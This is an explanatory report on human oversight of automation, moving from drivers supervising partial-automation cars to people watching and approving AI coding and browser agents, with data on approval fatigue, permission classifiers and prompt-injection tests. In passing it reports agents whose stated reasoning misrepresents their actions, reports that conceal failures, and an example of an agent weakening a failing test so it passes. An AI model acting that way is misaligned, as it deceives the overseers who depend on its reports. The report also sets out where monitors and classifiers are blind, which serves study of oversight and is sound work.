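Most experiments last about an hour, but owners use these systems for years. IIHS and MIT have come closest to studying ordinary use by lending volunteers camera-equipped cars for about four weeks. IIHS published the first results in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which it corrected after finding errors in how its analysts had coded the video. In the corrected results, ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, its Level 2 system, were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel.

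Ten people is a very small sample. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with 29 people in three groups. They counted activities that take a hand and the eyes, such as eating or handling a phone. Drivers in two groups did these things more often while using Pilot Assist in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group was distracted from the beginning, for more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

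The third group was also the only one to drive after Volvo had made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent. But its members also had to drive at least 100 miles of motorway a week, and their training had stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. Reagan and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences, so the group's results are not clear evidence against more urgent warnings. The finding that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it is more reliable.

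The Tesla study shows how drivers adapt to being monitored. Fourteen drivers who had never used partial automation drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. In about half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Most warnings stopped at the first stage, after about three seconds, usually because the driver nudged the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, initial warnings per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%.

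IIHS reports that the drivers also spent more of the time around each warning looking away, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel, so the 64% alone gives too favorable a picture. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them, and what would stop the warning. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers trained to believe that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that. Drivers also differed in ways the averages don't show. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out of Autopilot, and the lockouts evidently did little to deter that person.

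Not every study finds a steady decline in attention. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, participants had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time while the system was on, and this did not change significantly over five drives. Encountering the system's limits made no significant difference to this share, although drivers who did so looked at the instrument cluster more. City streets may hold attention better than motorways, or five drives may be too few for people to learn how much they can look away without consequence.

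### Whether monitored supervision is good enough

Imperfect supervision can still be worth having. Unaided drivers also eat and use their phones, so it is fairer to compare supervising drivers with them than with an ideal driver. Reminders do bring drivers' eyes back to the road. Of the 76 Volvo drivers whose car would not brake for the obstacle, 55 avoided it. Mueller and colleagues, whose Tesla drivers learned to game the warnings, also see reason for optimism in that learning, since people who adapt so quickly to a poor safeguard might adapt to a good one. In July 2026, Harkey told WTOP in *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that systems combining lane tracking with speed control "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he gave no figures and repeated his worry about distraction.

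IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions. If supervision worked as designers intend, a car watched by both a driver and an electronic system ought to crash less than a car watched by only one of them. The clearest evidence came from BMW and Nissan models that had been on the road for years. The Highway Loss Data Institute had studied them in 2021, and a new IIHS analysis confirmed that partial automation gave no additional safety benefit. Harkey described partial automation at the time as a convenience, comparable to power windows. Auto Dealer Today reports IIHS's caveat that the vehicles were five to eleven years old and newer systems might do better.

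The evidence of safety benefits is also weaker for Level 2 than for simpler technology. Field tests suggest that adaptive cruise control alone may bring safety benefits beyond those of collision warnings and automatic braking. According to IIHS, neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown similar benefits by 2020 once lane centring was added. One plausible reason is that a driver who still has to steer must keep looking at the road. In the original Volvo trial, drivers using adaptive cruise control alone were less likely to be disengaged than when driving manually.

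In 2020, Ian Reagan of IIHS said investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal crash involving partial automation whose investigation the institute had seen. Two later fatal crashes involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. According to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' summary of the NTSB's findings, the driver in Texas was searching for navigation information on the car's screen, and the driver in Pennsylvania was impaired and using a phone. These investigations cover fatal crashes and leave out the occasions when a supervising driver braked in time, so they cannot show how often supervision works.

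The crash records show no benefit, but that does not prove harm. On this evidence, a monitored Level 2 driver is probably about as safe as an ordinary driver, which may be acceptable to a private motorist who wants a more restful journey. The evidence is much weaker support for an employer or carmaker whose safety case counts the driver as a second line of defence. That case needs an estimate of how many failures the driver will miss, and the estimate should come from people who have used the same system for weeks, because newcomers on their first day will make the system look safer than it is.

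## Watching a software agent as it works

A driver supervises a car by looking at the road, but a person who supervises a software agent mostly has to read. A coding agent shows its reasoning in ordinary prose, the commands it runs, their results, and the lines it adds to files or deletes from them. With an agent that uses a web browser, the person sees the pages it opens and what it clicks and types. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, a catalogue entry on an OpenAI product that worked in its own browser, the user could see the agent's reasoning and a log of all its activity, and could pause or stop it at any time.

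To catch an error before it takes effect, the person has to spot the line that matters, work out what it will do, compare that with what they wanted, and stop the agent. Suppose someone asks an agent to clear out old test files, and it decides to empty a folder called "data". Only a person who knows that the folder also holds customer records will see the mistake, and the command may finish within a second. Their best chance of stopping it is to notice the planned step a few lines earlier, in the agent's reasoning or plan.

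An agent's stated reasoning is not always a good guide to what it will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. The command is better evidence, but it appears last, when the person watching has the least time to respond.

Watching a software agent is easier when people can undo its work. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so someone who notices a bad edit five minutes late can restore the file and lose only five minutes of work. Nobody can unsend an email, so the person watching has to catch a mistake before the agent sends it.

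### Modes that required the user to be present

OpenAI released its first browser agent, Operator, in January 2025 with a rule about the user's presence on sites where mistakes could be serious. Operator used websites by looking at screenshots and controlling a cursor and keyboard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial of the model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors, eight of which the user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication.

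Operator's main safeguard was to ask for confirmation before it completed a purchase, sent an email or did anything else with outside effects. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked on average 92% of the times it should have. In the remaining 8%, a user who was waiting for a request would not have received one. On certain sites, such as email services, OpenAI also required "watch mode", in which Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page and resumed only when they came back.

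Stopping when the user leaves is a good design, and a car on a motorway cannot do the same as safely. But watch mode checked whether the user was active on the page. Like a car that senses a hand on the wheel, it could not detect whether the person was following what was happening.

OpenAI kept watch mode when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3. ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator, also paused when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, had a similar rule for sites such as those of financial institutions, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI has since discontinued all three products. Its *ChatGPT agent* says that the agent is no longer available and that Operator's website has closed, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic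 work* gave 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working.

Their replacement is a browser that runs on a remote computer. According to an early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, at launch it worked only on public pages and could not sign in or pay for anything. Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that it could now use sites requiring a login. Under OpenAI's later instructions, a user can ask it to reconcile invoices and update accounting records, then close their computer. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or confirmation of a consequential action. A second model checks sign-in requests for signs of phishing. The instructions advise users to follow progress and check the result, but do not require them to watch. Users who want to follow each page can choose the separate browser in ChatGPT's desktop app.

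The user of a signed-in browser agent has therefore gone from supervising it to answering and approving its requests. One likely reason is that watching defeats the purpose of delegating. When Operator was new, Futurism quoted a user who found it "simply too slow" and compared using it to supervising a grandparent on Facebook. The same user complained that Operator did not ask for help when it clearly needed to, the kind of failure watch mode gave people a chance to catch. In testing, the o3 version asked for confirmation 94% of the times it should have, including for every financial transaction. If the cloud browser does about as well, roughly six in 100 actions that need confirmation will go ahead without it, possibly while the user is asleep.

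### How much there is to read

Even a user who stays at the screen will struggle to keep up with a fast agent. Language models write in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Assume that an agent writes 50 tokens a second and that its user reads 250 words a minute:

50 tokens × 0.75 words × 60 seconds = 2,250 words a minute

2,250 ÷ 250 = 9

The agent writes nine times as fast as the user reads. After ten minutes of continuous writing, a user who reads every word still has 80 minutes of reading left.

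Agents stop writing while commands run, so it also helps to look at how much they write between instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The last column below applies the assumed reading speed to its figures.

| Session | Agent's actions per prompt | Words written per prompt | Time to read them |
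|---|---|---|---|
| User rated a novice at the task | 5 | 600 | 2 minutes |
| Average | 10 | 2,400 | 10 minutes |
| User rated an expert at the task | 12 | 3,200 | 13 minutes |

The people best able to recognise an error have the most to read. These reading times are probably too short, because code takes longer to read than prose and the word counts cover only what the agent wrote. To judge an edit, the watcher may also need to look at the files the agent read before making it. Models are also getting faster, and Anthropic has offered a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast as usual, which would widen the ninefold gap to more than 22-fold.

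A driver doesn't study every metre of road but knows roughly where hazards appear. Someone watching an agent, by contrast, has to choose which ninth of the text to read before knowing which lines matter. They can improve the odds of catching a problem by reading only commands that delete, send, pay or publish. This catches a dangerous command if it runs long enough to be stopped, but misses an agent that has misunderstood the task and is carrying out the wrong one through harmless steps.

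Watching several agents at once is much harder. At the assumed speeds, one agent that writes for seven minutes in every hour produces enough text to occupy a reader for the whole hour. With four such agents, the reader can cover only a quarter of their output. If the person instead checks four screens in rotation, a minute each, every agent runs unwatched for three minutes at a time. The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds, so an agent can begin and finish a turn between two visits. Agents that work together can also fail because one doesn't pass on something another needs, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. Each agent's log might still look sensible when read on its own.

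### What Claude Code's users do

The best evidence on how people watch agents outside a laboratory comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), whose main result came up earlier. The study used two sources. Data from Claude Code let the researchers follow whole sessions and see when users interrupted. Data from Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build their own agents, was more varied, but the researchers could examine only individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running a piece of code. They took a random sample of 998,481 calls. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's own model, sort the sessions and calls by features such as complexity and human involvement instead of reading them themselves. They checked its work against internal data where they could.

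While Claude Code still asked for approval by default, people with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted Claude Code more often as they gained experience, from about 5% of turns at around ten sessions to about 9% later on.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic categorized the common reasons for both kinds of stop in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

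| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
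| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions supplied corrections or missing context, the kind of interruption most like a driver taking the wheel. If the proportion is the same among experienced users, they intervene this way in about three turns out of 100. The agent's questions are also weak evidence that it can detect when it is in trouble, since Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

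Between October 2025 and January 2026, the turn length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so the researchers suspect that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models.

On the public API, people were less involved in the harder work. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes marked calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic also classed 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, as irreversible.

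### Skilled supervision or growing trust

Anthropic interprets the Claude Code figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, interruptions rise because users are actively monitoring the agent, and a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the product and would benefit if there were no such rule, but its argument is reasonable.

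The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. But most turns may need no correction, so settling the question would require knowing what share of the agent's errors users catch, which an interruption rate doesn't measure.

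Suppose for simplicity that every interruption corrects an error. A new user's agent goes wrong in 10 turns out of 100, and the user interrupts five of them. If the agent still goes wrong in 10 turns a year later and the user interrupts nine, the user has become an excellent supervisor. But if the user has moved on to harder tasks and the agent now goes wrong in 30 turns, nine interruptions catch only 30% of the errors, down from 50%. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on more challenging work.

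The switch to automatic approval further complicates the comparison. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and the interruption rate may not count that refusal. Once the prompts are off, interrupting is the main way left to object. Interruptions could therefore rise while users object less often overall. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

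Between August and December 2025, human interventions per session among Anthropic's employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Good supervision of an improving agent would produce this pattern, but so would complacency, until something went badly wrong. The February study establishes that experienced users watch differently, but leaves open whether they watch well. Newcomers may no longer develop the same habits, now that auto mode is the default on several plans.

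### How developers judge an agent's work

Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues on the shortcuts that experienced developers used to oversee coding agents when they could not read everything. The developers treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and they assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts of a program.

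Relying on an agent's plan or on passing tests saves a developer a great deal of reading, and it usually works. But the agent may not do what its plan describes, and the tests may not cover its mistake. For example, an agent told to make a failing login test pass could weaken the test. The plan would still read "fix login test", and the test would pass, so a developer who relied on either or both would approve the change.

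Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. Experienced developers relied too much on the agent when working slightly outside their expertise, such as in an unfamiliar programming language. An employer might easily miss this risk because a senior engineer looks qualified to supervise an agent in any language.

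Knowledge of the particular task seems to help. In the 400,000 sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so most users directed the work without controlling its details. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users still ended in success verifiable from the transcript, compared with 4% of those with novices. This link is partly built into the measure, because the model that rated expertise counted correcting Claude, rather than being corrected by it, as one sign of an expert.

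### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, and her co-authors argue that the shortcuts are part of a larger decline, summed up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Bainbridge's irony that automation takes away the practice people need to intervene. Agents also give users a lot to read and make them act as the safety check while they try to get their own work done. Under that strain, people fall back on quick, habitual judgement and don't easily switch to slow analysis when a difficult case arrives. In time they lose the skill to analyse such cases at all.

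Software agents add a step that Bainbridge's process plants did not have. Companies train language models partly on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. A tired overseer will approve a plan because it reads fluently. If the developer counts that approval as success, training favours plans that are confident, simple and easy to skim, and these make the next overseer less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether the action was right.

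The evidence for this argument is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, and research linking heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking. Those findings concern people who hand over their work, so they don't show that overseeing a system wears a person down. Some oversight, such as reviewing code line by line, could preserve a skill. The evidence on tedium is more direct but consists of personal accounts, including one developer's complaint that the current arrangement makes the loop "stultifying". The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential failure rather than one they have observed.

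Mitchell and her co-authors answer three objections, one of which is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions while the person is still trying to follow a plan with many steps. That is a real difference, but the Claude Code figures show that people do adapt to agents. However, they may adapt by trusting the agents more, just as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

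Better explanations and logs help, but they won't fully solve the problem, as some people expect them to. Users rarely study explanations closely, a wrong explanation can increase their trust, and no interface will eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and her co-authors answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on the preferences of worn-out overseers could make matters worse. This is persuasive for now. A simpler response would also be to give an agent so little access that few of its mistakes need catching. Their remedies include that idea as limits on what the agent may do without approval.

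### Keeping a watcher able to watch

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups and divide the work between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them.

| Remedy | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The overseer records their own decision before seeing the agent's | Agreeing with whatever the agent proposes |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Too many small decisions |
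| Monitoring of the overseer | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the overseer catches | Lapses that nobody notices |
| Training and exercises | The overseer regularly does the task without AI | Loss of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, and shifts for long tasks | Fatigue |
| Role design | The overseer does not benefit when the output gets through | Reasons to approve too readily |

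Some of these measures suit review better than watching. Showing all the changes together works well for code, but it comes too late for an email that has already been sent. Rotation rests a tired watcher, but it needs a proper handover because the new watcher hasn't seen the first hour. Friction also has a commercial drawback, because early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to make them less reliant. Breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so they keep working when that judgement weakens.

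Planted errors, which Mitchell and her co-authors call canaries, come closest to measuring how many of an agent's errors a watcher catches, which the interruption figures don't show. Bainbridge worried that staged failures would teach operators to distrust the system, but a little more distrust may be healthy when an agent makes real mistakes. The larger drawbacks are that canaries are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to hunt for the planted errors and neglect the others. A small trial also gives only a rough estimate. If an employer plants 20 errors and the watcher catches 12, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%.

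## Approving an agent's actions one by one

An approval gate solves the problem of speed, because the agent waits for an answer. But it depends on people still reading the requests after the first few dozen, and evidence from 2026 suggests that many don't.

### How a permission prompt works

A language model cannot run commands itself. It writes a command, often a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), and the program around it either runs the command or asks the user. In Claude Code's manual mode, the program first checks the user's rules. If no rule covers the command, the program stops and shows it to the user, who can allow it once, allow it and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse.

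OpenAI's Codex asks for approval less often because it works inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can read files, edit certain folders and run commands without asking. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it must get approval to use the network, edit a file outside the permitted folders or open a new website in its browser, among other things.

Approving every step makes little sense for an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing, because the user learns almost nothing from a prompt like "click here". Designers therefore ask for approval of something larger. Codex asks the user to approve each app it wants to operate this way, while OpenAI's Operator asked before completing a purchase or sending an email. Approving an app is much broader, since someone who lets an agent into their email program hasn't considered any particular message it might delete.

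### Why approving becomes a reflex

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, but it means they get very little practice at refusing.

Careful reading also takes users a lot of time for little benefit. Suppose that checking a command properly takes 20 seconds. If one command in 500 is dangerous, the user reads for almost three hours, on average, to find each one. Clicking "approve" takes a second and almost never causes harm. Refusing interrupts the work, and the user may have to explain what the agent should do instead. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of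 being faster".

Even a user who reads an approval prompt carefully may not learn much from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on their files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that script contains.

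Salerno and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care in such answers, so the true figures are likely to be worse.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A command can delete data or expose a password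 without leaving any trace in the code, a risk that developers may overlook if they reasonably see the code as the product and commands as just a means of producing it.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, but warning them in training is a weak remedy. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also less careful than other developers on six of the seven types of action.

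The study did link one habit, inspecting diffs, to closer attention. Developers who inspected these line-by-line lists of an agent's changes were less likely to uncritically approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Many users turn off some or all prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point either turned off every check or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with all checks off. Approval fatigue thus leads people to approve without reading and then to look for a setting that removes the prompts.

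### The test with planted commands

Approval rates don't show how many dangerous commands people catch, so Anthropic ran a test. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

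Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode's classifier, an AI model that classifies actions as ones to allow or block. The post gives the totals and the disagreements, and the other cells below come from subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 | 1,053 |

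The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the planted command appeared at a random point in the session. If hasty testers reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, that difference would explain part of the drop.

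A fair comparison would also account for the harmless work each reviewer stopped, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic did not publish that figure for this test. The closest one is from March, when an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' sessions.

### Twenty dangerous commands in 10,000

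Suppose that an agent asks for approval 10,000 times and that 20 of the commands are dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's test:

people catch 20 × 13.6% ≈ 3, and 17 run

the classifier catches 20 × 89% ≈ 18, and 2 run

Testers who had already answered 50 prompts would catch only one. Even at five seconds per prompt, the 10,000 answers would take nearly 14 hours.

The classifier would also stop about 40 of the 9,980 harmless commands (0.4%), so it would block 58 commands in total, nearly one in three of them dangerous. A block therefore deserves a person's attention more than an ordinary prompt does, since only one prompt in 500 concerns a dangerous command. People who approve 97% of prompts refuse 300 in 10,000, and on these figures about three of the 300 would be dangerous. Many of the other refusals may be sensible, since a user can turn down a safe command because it is the wrong way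 to do the job.

### Asking less often

The oldest remedy is the allowlist, a set of rules naming commands that can run without a prompt. A rule might cover the command that runs a project's tests, so the user approves it once and isn't asked again. Rules can also forbid actions, and in Claude Code these rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips all other checks.

Allowlists work when they are narrow. OpenAI advises allowing a precise command such as "cargo test" (which runs the tests of a program written in Rust) and warns against allowing everything that begins with "python", since an agent can write any program in Python. People often choose broad rules anyway. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule for shell commands, and Anthropic judged most of these rules roughly equivalent to allowing anything. Trębacz, Arnesen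 and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had similarly broad rules for Python. One person's settings always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex that had its safeguards off.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether rules written in plain language are easier for people who aren't programmers. The study had 113 participants from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group used an automatic reviewer, which let some actions through and passed the rest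 to the person. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The rules gave the weakest protection because people left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were then asked about. Yan is not certain why they approved more than the other groups did, but they may have felt that they had already done the careful part by writing the rules.

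A sandbox cuts the number of prompts without requiring anyone to predict individual commands. The agent can act freely inside the sandbox, and a prompt appears only when the agent needs something outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and would never have prompted the user. However, Anthropic notes that somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that network access breaks the isolation. The sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, so an agent could still ruin the project it is working on, and the user would need an earlier version to restore.

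In plan review, the person decides before the work begins. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files but not edit the source code until the user has seen its plan. Users reject 39% of plans, about 13 times the rate at which they refuse individual commands. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it is written in ordinary language and describes the whole approach, which the user is likely to have an opinion about. Saying no is also easier because the agent has not yet done any work that would go to waste.

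People may reject a safe plan because it doesn't do what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how much danger they caught. Rejecting such a plan is still useful. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% mentioned an agent that misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% mentioned a risky command. Plan review suits the more common problem, but it does little about a dangerous command that the plan never mentioned, so it cannot replace checks on the commands themselves.

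### Letting a classifier decide

Auto mode keeps the check on each action but takes the user out of most of them. As Anthropic described it in March, an action passes through these steps:

1. If the action only reads or searches, or if one of the user's narrow rules allows it, it runs. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any code.
2. If it edits a file inside the project folder, it runs, because the user can review and undo such edits later.
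3. Everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to a quick first check, whose instructions tell the model to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick check objects, the model considers the same action again with step-by-step reasoning, and its second answer stands.
5. If the answer is no, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get round the block.

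The second look is meant to avoid needless interruptions. On its own, the quick check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would be about 850 in the worked example instead of 40. However, adding the second look raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removed the contents because attackers can hide instructions in them (prompt injection). Without this context, the classifier may be unable to judge some actions. For example, if an agent deletes a job by its number, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

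Claude Code goes back to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running without a screen and nobody is there to ask, the session ends. Auto mode never allows a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to switch modes or run the command personally.

This makes the person's duty more like receptivity. They can do other work, and by the time a request reaches them, repeated blocks have already marked something as unusual. But people can still answer badly when asked at the right moment. In Yan's study, the automatic reviewer passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. This is a good reason to return most refusals to the agent, as Claude Code does, and involve the user only when the agent cannot find another way.

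New sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, with manual mode used where auto mode is unavailable. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's advice has loosened quickly. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature, recommended using it only in isolated environments. The company now recommends personal review mainly for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

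### How other agents handle approval

OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. The designs differ in what they check and when they stop.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, edits inside the project, actions under the user's narrow rules | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's bare actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
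| When it stops the agent | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What happens then | Manual approvals return | The agent's current turn ends |

OpenAI gives its reviewer more information, and therefore more text that an attacker or the agent could use to mislead it. Codex's reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer then checks again. Users still decide whether to approve each app that an agent operates on the screen.

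Trębacz and colleagues report that 720 of their 10,000 actions left the sandbox. Auto-review allowed 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user received three requests instead of 720. On invented cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the reviewer refused 90.3%. This is close to Anthropic's 89%, but the two companies used different tests.

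Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack both products with prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The reviewers account for little of that gap. With permission checks off, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude's latest models and 19.03% against the OpenAI model. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

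Outside coding, users often have fewer options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents that work on the web, on the desktop and in browsers. It found that the only alternative to constant requests tended to be AI safeguards, which users could not always control. Most of the five agents let people change permissions they had already granted, but few of the research systems in the same survey did.

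### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic designed the test, chose the commands and sells the product that performed best. It has disclosed much of the method, but outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for models that review agents' actions, notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released an open set of test cases based on real incidents, although OpenAI has published Auto-review's code.

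The independent evidence supports the first half of Anthropic's argument better than the second. The surveys by Wu and Salerno found that many people approve without reading. Whether a classifier does better depends heavily on the kind of danger. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits, such as how much to delete, were not. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81% of those that overstepped the limits. At that rate, it would catch about four of the 20 dangerous commands in the worked example, instead of 18.

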